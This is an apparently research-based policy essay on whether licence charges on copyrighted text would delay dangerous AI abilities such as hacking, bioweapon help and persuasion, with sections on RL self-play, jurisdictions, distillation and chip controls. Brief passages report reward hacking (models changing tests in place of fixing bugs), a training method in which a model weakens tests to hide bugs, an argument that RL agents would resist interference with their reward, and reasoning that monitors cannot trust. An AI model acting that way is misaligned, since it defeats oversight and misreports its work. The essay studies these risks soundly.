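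Musicians have had a harder time, because a hip-hop record may use pieces of dozens of others. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* that sampling even a two-second guitar chord required permission. "Get a license or do not sample," the judges wrote. They noted that a musician could still replay the chord in a studio. Many now do, because a new performance needs the songwriter's permission but not that of the recording's owner. Another appeals court rejected the ruling in 2016, in a case about a horn on Madonna's "Vogue".

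The workaround suits a song that borrows one riff, but not the dense collages of samples that some groups made in the late 1980s. In *Creative License* (2011), Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated that the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* and Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* would have lost several dollars on every copy at modern licence rates. Artists kept making records, but hardly any of them made collages that dense.

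### Three patented algorithms

Software developers have also had to work around patents on mathematical methods. These cases have no control groups, but they show in detail how long a workaround takes and what it leaves out.

The GIF image format shrinks files with a method called LZW (Lempel-Ziv-Welch), which builds a dictionary of patterns in the file and replaces each repeat with a short code. The online service CompuServe released GIF in 1987, and the format became popular. In December 1994, CompuServe announced that software developers would need a licence from Unisys, which owned the patent on LZW. Within days, programmers on the internet were designing a replacement, PNG. It uses an older method that replaces each repeat with a reference to an earlier copy, and then gives common symbols shorter codes.

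The programmers had a nearly final design by March 1995, and the web's standards body approved it in October 1996. PNG was better than GIF in most respects, with smaller files and millions of colours instead of 256. But Microsoft's browser didn't display PNG's partial transparency properly until 2006, three years after the American patent expired. PNG also didn't support animation, so people who wanted moving images stayed with GIF.

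Arithmetic coding stores symbols in as few bits as their probabilities allow. A symbol that appears 90 percent of the time carries only 0.15 bits, but the older method, Huffman coding, must use a whole number of bits for each symbol, so at least 1. The JPEG standard for photographs, approved in 1992, permits both methods. IBM, AT&T and Mitsubishi held patents on the arithmetic version, so almost everyone used Huffman coding.

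JPEG combines symbols in a way that avoids most of this waste, but working around the patents still made files perhaps 5 to 10 percent larger. The patents have expired, but most programs still can't open a JPEG that uses arithmetic coding, so people have little reason to make one. The saving in file size was worth more for video, so the H.264 standard of 2003 includes an arithmetic coder, and manufacturers paid for licences.

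In 1999 David Lowe of the University of British Columbia published SIFT, a method that finds distinctive points in a picture and describes each with 128 numbers. A program can then recognise the same point in another photograph taken from nearer or at a different angle. The university patented the method but let researchers use it. SURF, a faster alternative from 2006, was also patented. In 2011 Ethan Rublee and colleagues at the robotics company Willow Garage published ORB, which describes each point with 256 yes-or-no comparisons of brightness and is free for anyone to use.

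ORB's inventors reported that it was about a hundred times faster than SIFT and worked as well in many situations. ORB handles large changes in scale less well, and developers who needed SIFT's accuracy in a product had to pay for a license or wait until the patent expired in 2020. The patent only partly explains ORB's invention, because speed was an equally important reason.

| Patented method | Free alternative | Time until the alternative was ready | What users lost |
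|---|---|---|---|
| LZW, in GIF | PNG | Under 2 years to a standard, about 12 to full browser support | Animation |
| Arithmetic coding, in JPEG | Huffman coding | None, since it already existed | 5 to 10 percent more storage |
| SIFT | ORB | 12 years from publication, 7 from the grant of the patent | Accuracy when scale changes a lot |

In all three cases developers avoided the patented method and still got most of what they wanted. PNG took months to design but a decade to be adopted everywhere. An AI company wouldn't face that adoption delay, because it can change its training data without its users changing anything.

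### Substitutes, bargaining and the number of owners

Whether a patent or copyright redirects work or reduces it depends mainly on how good the substitutes are. There are many ways to compress a picture, but a particular gene has only one sequence, and a scientist who needs it can't use another gene's. Ordinary prose is more like compression methods, because a developer that loses access to one newspaper can train on other writing in the same language. The experiments with openly licensed and generated text suggest that the developer's model will lose little ability in coding or school maths. Laboratory measurements and specialist manuals are more like gene sequences, because other text can't easily replace them.

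An intellectual property right does no harm to later work if the owner and the user can agree on terms, but Celera and its customers often couldn't. A company with an idea for a diagnostic test had to explain the idea to Celera, which might then develop the test itself. Companies also tended to negotiate after spending money on research, when they could no longer credibly walk away. The agreement between DuPont and the NIH removed these problems by giving every academic the same simple terms.

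AI developers have one advantage over Celera's customers in that they have no secret to reveal, since every publisher knows what they want the text for. They have already signed dozens of deals with large publishers. Licensing from individual authors is harder, because finding and negotiating with one author can easily cost more than one book is worth to the model.

The number of owners can work in either direction. If a product needs several patents, separate owners charge more in total than a single owner would. Suppose a manufacturer would sell 100 machines with no royalty, and one fewer for each dollar of royalty. A single owner would charge $50 per machine, and the manufacturer would sell 50 machines. With N separate owners, each charges 100/(N + 1) dollars. Four owners would charge $20 each, or $80 together, and the manufacturer would sell only 20 machines. The owners would also be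 worse off, collecting $1,600 in total instead of $2,500. Patent pools exist partly to solve this problem, but the musicians who made hip-hop collages faced it without a pool.

Training data mostly doesn't work like this, because a developer rarely needs any particular text. If each owner has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, a company that needs 20 patents for a product will get all of them only 36 percent of the time. With the same odds, a developer that asks for 20 million articles will get about 19 million, and its model will be hardly any worse. Owners whose texts can replace one another also have to compete on price.

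A leading company training on general text is therefore most like the users of PNG and JPEG, who gave up something minor and carried on. A small laboratory is more like the newcomers to mouse genetics, who didn't do the research until access became cheap. The equivalent of Celera's genes would be a body of scientific data that has one owner, is protected by access controls that work, and exists nowhere else. Few of the texts in the current lawsuits fit that description.

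## Which abilities a general charge would delay

A general charge would delay some abilities more than others because substitutes for protected text work much better in some subjects than in others. The delay would be long only where models learn an ability mainly from protected text and developers have no cheap replacement for it.

The table compares the main dangerous abilities, the general skills behind them and two protective uses. The last column is an inference from the other three, and nobody has trained matched models to test it.

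| Ability | Main training inputs and their owners | Can a program check the work? | Likely effect of a charge on protected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | Public code (programmers, often under open licences), published records of known flaws, practice targets (developers) | Yes, on a test system | Very small |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | The same, plus past repairs and tests | Mostly | Very small |
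| Writing software | Public code, manuals, forum answers (programmers, companies, websites) | Mostly | Small |
| Mathematics | Problems, textbooks, papers (authors and publishers, though many papers are free) | Often | Small |
| Help with biological weapons | Research papers (publishers and authors), genetic sequences (mostly free), laboratory measurements | Rarely | Moderate at most |
| Designing vaccines | The same, plus clinical trials and drug companies' own records | Rarely | Moderate |
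| Persuasion | News, books, online arguments (publishers, authors, websites), users' chats (developers) | Only by asking people | Small once a model writes well |

The entries for software depend on programmers' habit of giving code away. The Stack, a collection released in 2022, contains 3.1 terabytes of source code under licences that let almost anyone reuse it. These licences usually require a credit to the programmer, which a model doesn't give, and some programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this in 2022. A lot of other public code has no licence. So code carries some legal risk too, but a charge aimed at publishers' prose would hardly affect it. The Comma models, trained only on openly licensed text, did especially well at coding.

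### Learning by trial and error

Code has a second advantage: a computer can run it. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a model on checkable tasks, such as writing a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, ignoring repeats.

1. The model writes eight solutions. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A program runs each solution on lists with known answers. Six solutions sort the list and return the next-to-last number. They get 1, 2, 3 right, but for 4, 5, 5 they return 5 instead of 4. The other two remove repeats first and pass both tests.
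3. The two that pass get a reward of 1 and the six that fail get 0, so the average is 0.25.
4. The training program subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful solutions more likely and those in the failures less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with many thousands of other tasks.

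The developer pays for computing and for someone to write the tasks and tests, but not for correct solutions, because nobody had to write them. However, if all eight of the model's solutions to a task fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

### Models that set their own tasks

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to do without human task-writers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent coding puzzles and solve them. The model has to predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs and checks the answers.

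The model also gets a reward for inventing useful puzzles. The reward is 0.875 if it solves the puzzle in one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it in seven, and zero if it always or never solves it. This pushes the model to invent puzzles at the edge of its ability, so the puzzles become harder as it improves.

Zhao and colleagues gave two models with 7 billion parameters further training only on code. Their average scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on maths tests, and by 3.2 and 5.0 points on coding tests. The better model's overall average beat those of similar models trained on thousands of human-written problems, but some models trained specifically on maths problems still did better at maths. The "zero" in the title is an overstatement, because both models had already been pretrained on huge amounts of human text.

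Real software is much messier than short puzzles. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, gave a model complete software projects to break and repair. In one role, the model breaks the code and weakens the project's tests to hide the damage. In the other, it repairs the code, guided by the tests it weakened. A program confirms that the tests passed before the damage and fail after it. The bug-making role scores 0.82 for a bug that one in ten attempts repairs, 0.10 for one that half the attempts repair, and −0.8 for one that every attempt or no attempt repairs.

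This training raised the model's scores on two standard software-repair benchmarks by 10.4 and 7.8 points. It also beat training on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected for the same projects. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, and this training included no such descriptions. But when Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it settled into trivial one-line changes, so they had to tell it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

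*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to long jobs that involve several applications, without tasks or demonstrations written by people. *SWE-growth* (2026) also builds on the idea but uses some human data, training its bug-maker on problems that programmers have already resolved. It targets new bugs at whatever the repairing model failed to fix in the previous round.

Models can't yet improve indefinitely in this way. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which teaches models to use software tools, the smaller models peaked around the third of five rounds and then stalled or got slightly worse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that, whatever the reward, a coding model's training collapsed irreversibly unless a filter limited which invented tasks it could train on. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes plateaus in long runs to task-writing models that learn to exploit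 their own reward.

Wei and colleagues describe a more basic limit. A model that trains only on tasks it invents can't learn anything beyond what it already knows and what the rules of its environment imply. Someone with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have learned from building large systems. Their method uses real projects for this reason, so it still needs human work in the form of code.

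### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts before the training and once in two afterwards. This is a large practical improvement, but the training only made an existing ability more reliable, because the original model already had a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

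Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on competition maths problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This changed only about 4 percent of the tokens, yet recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined this way solved 67.5 percent and the trained model only 61.4 percent, so the training had also made the model's answers less varied.

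*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training often stops at the limit of what a model can already do because every attempt at a problem beyond that limit fails, leaving no reward to learn from. The paper argues that a well-chosen sequence of tasks can move the limit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that long training runs extended what models could solve on some hard coding tasks, while progress on others levelled off. It also reports that the training helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), what a model learned in pretraining partly determines which strategies reinforcement learning can later select.

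If so, text and reinforcement learning are partly complements. Pachocki takes this view, writing that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Zhao and colleagues also found that stronger starting models gained more. Their coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. These models differ in size, so the result doesn't show how having less text would affect the gains, but a model trained on too little text would probably gain less.

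*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) also estimates how fast models improve when their pretraining doesn't. Ivanov compared 19 downloadable models released over 18 months, measuring how well each one predicted text before its later training and how well the finished model scored on an index that combines many tests. The best downloadable models gained about 13.3 points a year on the index. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores rose 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent as much, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent.

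By this estimate, if a data cost froze pretraining for two years, models would gain about 14 points instead of 27 and end up roughly a year behind. A licence fee is unlikely to freeze pretraining, so the actual delay should be shorter. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, and some of the 6.9 points may come from distillation.

Making an existing ability more reliable often matters about as much for safety as adding a new one. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps, and any failed step ruins it. A model that completes each step 80 percent of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds about two times out of three.

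### Hacking

AI models' hacking skill has risen quickly in 2026, and the evidence suggests that it comes with programming skill. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, but it makes sense if attacking software mostly requires understanding it very well.

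The improvement was abrupt. When Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's previous best public model a set of known flaws in Firefox, it produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's testers at AISI, also reports an improvement, most significantly on simulated attacks that take many steps.

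Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Anthropic's next version, Mythos 5, improved on Mythos Preview only modestly.

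The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more because they searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saves people time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

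A charge on prose would probably have done little to prevent any of this. Security skill draws on some protected text, such as textbooks and paid research reports, but code and practice matter more. Practice is also easy to grade. Carlini and colleagues point out that a standard program can detect when software misuses its memory, which causes many serious flaws. When an earlier Claude model used that check on Firefox, all 112 bugs it reported were real.

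Carlini and colleagues say that whatever makes a model better at repairing software flaws also makes it better at exploiting them. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with earlier tools for finding bugs automatically, but warn that the transition could be rough. A general charge does nothing to help defenders during it, because the charge barely affects either ability. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did, gives them a head start.

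### Biology and medicine

In biology, a general charge would apply to more of what models learn from, but it would cover useful and dangerous knowledge alike. Genetic sequences and protein structures are mostly free, so the charge would fall on papers, and only on some of them. Since July 2025, the NIH has required papers on research it funds to be free to read as soon as a journal publishes them, but that does not always make them free to copy. Many older papers are still behind paywalls.

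A developer can't replace specialist biology papers with self-set exercises as easily as it can replace coding material. To find out whether a changed protein behaves as a model predicted, someone usually has to make the protein and test it, which can take weeks. Computer simulations can check some predictions faster, but only as well as their accuracy allows. A developer that lost access to the papers might therefore fall behind for some time.

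That loss could easily fall on medicine, the only subject in which crawler blocks clearly hurt the model Fan and colleagues trained. Their tests covered ordinary medical knowledge, and nobody has shown that the same blocks reduce knowledge relevant to weapons. Most medical writing is about patients and treatments, so a charge on all of it would probably remove far more useful knowledge than hazardous knowledge.

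A general charge may even slow vaccine work more than it slows misuse. A vaccine developer has to know about immune responses, clinical trials, side effects, manufacturing and regulation. Journals and drug companies own much of the writing on these subjects. Someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need to know how to run a safe trial. This is a guess about which texts matter, but it suggests that a general charge could lead to harmful capabilities arriving before the protections against them.

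Scientific publishers' licence fees would probably delay the largest companies only briefly, because the fees are tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model. University laboratories that train their own medical models would find them harder to pay. Filtering out only the small share of biological text that is hazardous would let these laboratories use the rest.

### Persuasion

A charge on prose may not delay persuasive writing much, although that ability looks the most exposed because models learn it from journalism, speeches, novels and arguments between strangers. A model needs only a fraction of the world's prose to write fluently, and its persuasiveness seems to depend more on what developers do afterwards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people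 and measured how far people's opinions moved. Training the models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. Both could matter more than making the model larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary the amount of licensed text, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about data costs. The results do suggest that a developer could use conversations with its users as a substitute. Persuasion can't be tested automatically the way code can, but a company with millions of users already has their conversations and can see how they respond. In the same experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so losing access to good reporting might not slow a developer that only wanted to change minds.

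### Whether the redirected path is riskier

Some people who worry about AI would dislike this redirection even if it slowed overall progress. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write, while reinforcement learning rewards it for achieving a result by whatever means work. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning to plan far ahead would have reason to stop people from interfering with its reward. If they are right, a licence fee that moved effort from imitation to reinforcement learning could make AI more dangerous for a given level of ability.

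Today's models already show a mild version of the problem, because they sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues restored the original tests before grading each repair, in case the model had changed them instead of fixing the bug. They also deleted the project's history so that the model couldn't look up the undamaged code. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their models occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they ask for more research on the safety of this kind of training. A few such passages are weak evidence without a comparison showing how often a model trained on human-written tasks would produce them.

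*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that a model's written reasoning leads to the answer, or that a reader can use it to check the answer. A monitor could then be reading an explanation that had little to do with what the model did. This weakens one argument for worrying less about these models, which is that a monitor can read their reasoning.

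Many rules for advanced AI cover models according to how much computing was used to train them. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects that if developers get more of their progress from methods other than pretraining, such rules will miss some important models, and regulators will face more companies and new kinds of risk. He wrote when pretraining seemed to be stalling. Cotra and Denain found that the error of OpenAI's models has since fallen much faster, so large pretraining runs still matter. But regulators who watch only pretraining would miss the half of the progress measured by Ivanov that came from other methods.

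The main counterargument is that the redirected path leads to narrower systems. The survey of reasoning models reports that a model that improves at checkable tasks gains much less in general knowledge, so it might be less able to plan something harmful in the wider world. Good tasks are also expensive outside coding and maths. In medicine or law, specialists have to write the problems and decide what counts as a good answer, and their time costs more per token than a licensed book. A developer that avoids paying publishers may therefore have to pay these specialists instead.

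Both points are reasonable, but they are weakest for the abilities that pose the most immediate danger. Programming and closely related skills, including hacking, are the ones that remain cheap to train. Wei and colleagues have shown that a model can produce its own practice material for software repair, so the cost of specialists won't slow progress there much. A system that knew little history or medicine could still be very good at breaking into computers.

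Reinforcement learning does not always move models away from human values. Kaplan describes it as the stage that also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The danger depends on what developers reward, which data costs don't determine.

Developers invested heavily in reinforcement learning because it made their models better at work that customers pay for, and they would have done so even if text were free. Licence fees that add a few percent to a large company's computing bill would probably change that investment very little. A court order that barred developers from using most copyrighted prose would push them much harder towards checkable tasks, but it would also leave them with weaker models to start from.

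## Whether developers elsewhere escape the cost

A developer that faces a large licensing bill or a court order in one country can train its model in another. Copyright law is national and mostly applies where the copying takes place. The engineers can stay in London while the computers that copy the text run in Tokyo or Singapore. This works only if the other country allows the copying and the developer can sell the finished model in its main markets.

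### Where a company can train without paying

| Place | Can a company train on protected text for free? | Main limits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually | Not if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | Yes | The company needs lawful access to the text |
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Courts are still deciding how far the exception covers AI training |
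| United Kingdom | Usually not | The data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research |
| India | Yes, for now | The court ruling is provisional and under appeal |
| China | Unclear | Developers must respect intellectual property, with no general exception for training |

Japan's rule is the broadest. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets people use a work for any purpose other than enjoying what it expresses. Using a novel to adjust a model's parameters, unlike reading it for pleasure, does not count as enjoyment. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* explains that the exception covers text and data mining by any means, including for profit. It does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Japanese government's standard example is copying a database sold for data analysis.

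Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows "computational data analysis", including for profit, and voids contract terms that forbid it. A website's terms of use therefore can't prohibit training in Singapore. But a developer that bypasses a paywall isn't covered, because the Act requires lawful access.

The European Union has two exceptions, both from a 2019 directive. Article 3 lets research organisations mine text for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine text for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) point out in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* that it is uncertain whether Article 4 covers everything that happens in training. In November 2025 a Munich court held that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

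Britain considered copying the European approach, a copyright exception with an opt-out for rights holders. After most respondents to a consultation rejected it, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dropped it as the preferred policy without naming a replacement.

In India, a government committee and a court have differed on whether developers should pay to train on copyrighted works. In December 2025 the committee proposed a mandatory licence, under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work but would owe royalties set by law (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. The judge provisionally treated training as "private or personal use, including research", even when a commercial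 company does it (Bhalla and Singhal, *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*). He also thought that model development would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*).

Neither the ruling nor the proposal is final. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law allows only "fair dealing", not the broader American fair use (Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026)). The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

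### Selling into a stricter market

A country can try to prevent this escape by applying its rules to models that companies sell there, wherever they trained them. The EU's AI Act does this to some extent. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and its preamble extends this duty to training in other countries. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, so Kyrychenko and colleagues go too far when they write that foreign companies must also follow all of it.

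The duty restores only a small part of the cost. A developer that leaves out opted-out pages owes no one a fee. In the test by Fan and colleagues, leaving those pages out hardly reduced general ability, though the loss could grow as more owners opt out.

Britain has no such rule. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had happened in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it doesn't store Getty's pictures. The case was under appeal in March 2026. If the ruling stands, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without paying British copyright owners.

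The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, considers requiring licences for imported models too. It warns that some developers might then delay their models in Britain or leave the market. If the licences cost $400 million and a developer expected to earn $150 million from British customers, it would leave. If the EU had the same rule and the developer expected to earn another $600 million there, it would buy the licences, and it could then sell in Britain at no extra cost if the same licences satisfied both rules. A strict rule in one medium-sized market may therefore only deprive that market of models, while the same rule in several large markets could make developers pay for licences wherever they train their models.

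There is little evidence that developers would leave. The assessment cites Meta, which withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But Meta was mainly worried about data protection rules, and the assessment itself notes that companies haven't withdrawn models over the EU's transparency requirements.

India could most directly impose the cost on developers who train elsewhere. The Delhi court rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian law didn't apply because its servers and training were abroad. The judge found it sufficient that OpenAI sells to Indian users. The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports that under the committee's proposal, developers would owe royalties only once they launch a product commercially. A charge on sales is harder to avoid than a charge on copying because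 developers can move training abroad more easily than they can move their customers.

### Whether the rules move research and investment

In *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research*, Christian Handke and co-authors compared academic publications across countries. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research output where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent to mine text. Among those countries, the share was even smaller where the rule of law was stronger, which suggests that the law deterred researchers who expected it to be enforced. But countries that allow mining without consent may differ in other ways, and a smaller share of data-mining papers doesn't mean less research overall.

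Britain seems to show the same pattern with AI models. UK companies developed about 11 percent of the world's notable models from 2010 to 2014, about 3 percent from 2020 to 2024, and none in 2025. The UK government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in British data centres. A paper published by Onward, a centre-right think tank, blames copyright law and points out that even Stability AI, a London company, trains entirely abroad.

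But copyright probably isn't the main cause. Britain also has expensive electricity and too few computers of the right kind. About a third of its AI start-ups say they are considering moving, but they mention funding and access to a larger market more often than regulation. Much of the work has stayed in Britain, where developing leading models still contributes about £2 billion a year to the economy, because researchers can design a model in London and train it in another country. A cost that moves only the training run changes where the chips are but hardly slows research.

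Projects that can't move abroad are more affected by the cost. For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people from European projects, most of them building open models with public money. Nearly all the interviewees came from research institutions that could have claimed the Article 3 exception. Most of these institutions respected opt-outs anyway, either to protect their reputation or because companies would be free to use the finished models.

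Opt-outs take many forms, and some appear only in a website's terms of use. One interviewee said that checking those terms would use a significant part of the project's entire computing budget. Another project, HPLT, spent €6 million cleaning web text in 200 languages, and it isn't clear whether the project can legally share the result. The Dutch project GPT-NL left out Wikipedia because its licence might have required releasing the model on the same terms. In Slovenia, researchers negotiated with the National Library for two years before they could use its copyrighted books.

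These difficulties led to some redirection. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building models for Europe's languages, needed another 100 billion words for each of the smaller languages and got them by machine translation. The interviews can't show how much better the models would have been under looser rules, and people who campaign for such rules wrote the study. But the interviews do show that legal uncertainty burdens institutions like a Slovenian university, which can't do its job from Singapore. Nobody fears that its small language model will help build a weapon.

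### Pirated libraries, distillation and open weights

A developer can also avoid paying without moving anything, most crudely by downloading a pirated library. In January 2025 the people who run Anna's Archive, one of the largest, wrote that they had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, and that most American companies had lost interest when they realised the collection was illegal. They have an interest in seeming important, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already disclosed in a 2024 paper that it trained a model on books from the archive.

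American companies used pirated libraries too, and Anthropic's settlement required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated files. Nothing comparable has happened to the archive's Chinese customers. Enforcement therefore makes piracy expensive only for companies with assets in countries where authors can sue.

A developer that uses distillation doesn't need the original text, because it trains its model on a rival model's answers to many thousands of questions. The rival developer has already paid for the books and for the specialists who wrote its training exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this kind of training in their terms of use, but those terms bind only customers, and a customer can lie about who it is.

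In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000 in total. The same number of tokens would cost $480 million at the price of the Bartz books. Anthropic responded with programs that detect suspicious patterns of questions, stricter identity checks, and warnings to other companies. These measures make distillation slower and riskier, but a company can't stop it completely while selling answers to the public.

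Building on an open-weight model is usually legal and even cheaper. The Slovenian project, GAMS, took a model already trained mostly on English and continued training it in Slovene, so it didn't have to gather trillions of English tokens itself. In 2023 Stanford researchers combined this method with distillation. They spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and use them to train the smallest version of Meta's Llama to follow instructions.

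Unlike piracy, distillation and open weights depend on somebody else having trained a strong model first. If higher data costs slowed the leading companies, the companies copying them would slow down too. But if the costs slowed only companies with smaller budgets, those companies could still get close behind the leaders cheaply by copying them. This matters for safety because a dangerous capability that was new last year is still dangerous when a cheaper model acquires it.

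### Why chips are harder to replace than text

US efforts to slow Chinese AI by restricting chips are a useful comparison because developers can't copy chips. In 2022, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The United States banned H800 sales to China too in October 2023, but DeepSeek had H800s and trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

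The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how its engineers got around the slow connections:

- They divided most of the model into many small "experts" and used only a few for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion work on any one token.
- They limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced the traffic between machines.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each chip to handle communication, and scheduled it to run while the others calculated.
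- They did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saved memory and time.

DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Some of these methods existed before the restrictions, and DeepSeek had good reason to save money anyway. Still, much of the work responded to the particular weakness of the H800, so a shortage of chips redirected research, much as China's own limits on rare earths had done elsewhere.

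DeepSeek's methods don't show that the chip restrictions failed, because DeepSeek published them and a company with more chips can use them too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. AI developers seldom say that restrictions on text are their problem.

Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they didn't have to import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown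 threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot would benefit from persuading Washington that the rule was too harsh. But even half that delay would be longer than the seven weeks a developer might lose to a cheap bulk licence for text.

The difference arises because one leaked dataset can supply every company, while a chip can do only one company's work at a time. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for the cost of computing. The run would take 14 weeks on 30,000 chips and more than a year on 7,500.

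Smugglers do get chips into China. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, a sixth of the larger cluster. Text is easier to smuggle than chips, because one hard drive can hold a good part of the world's public text.

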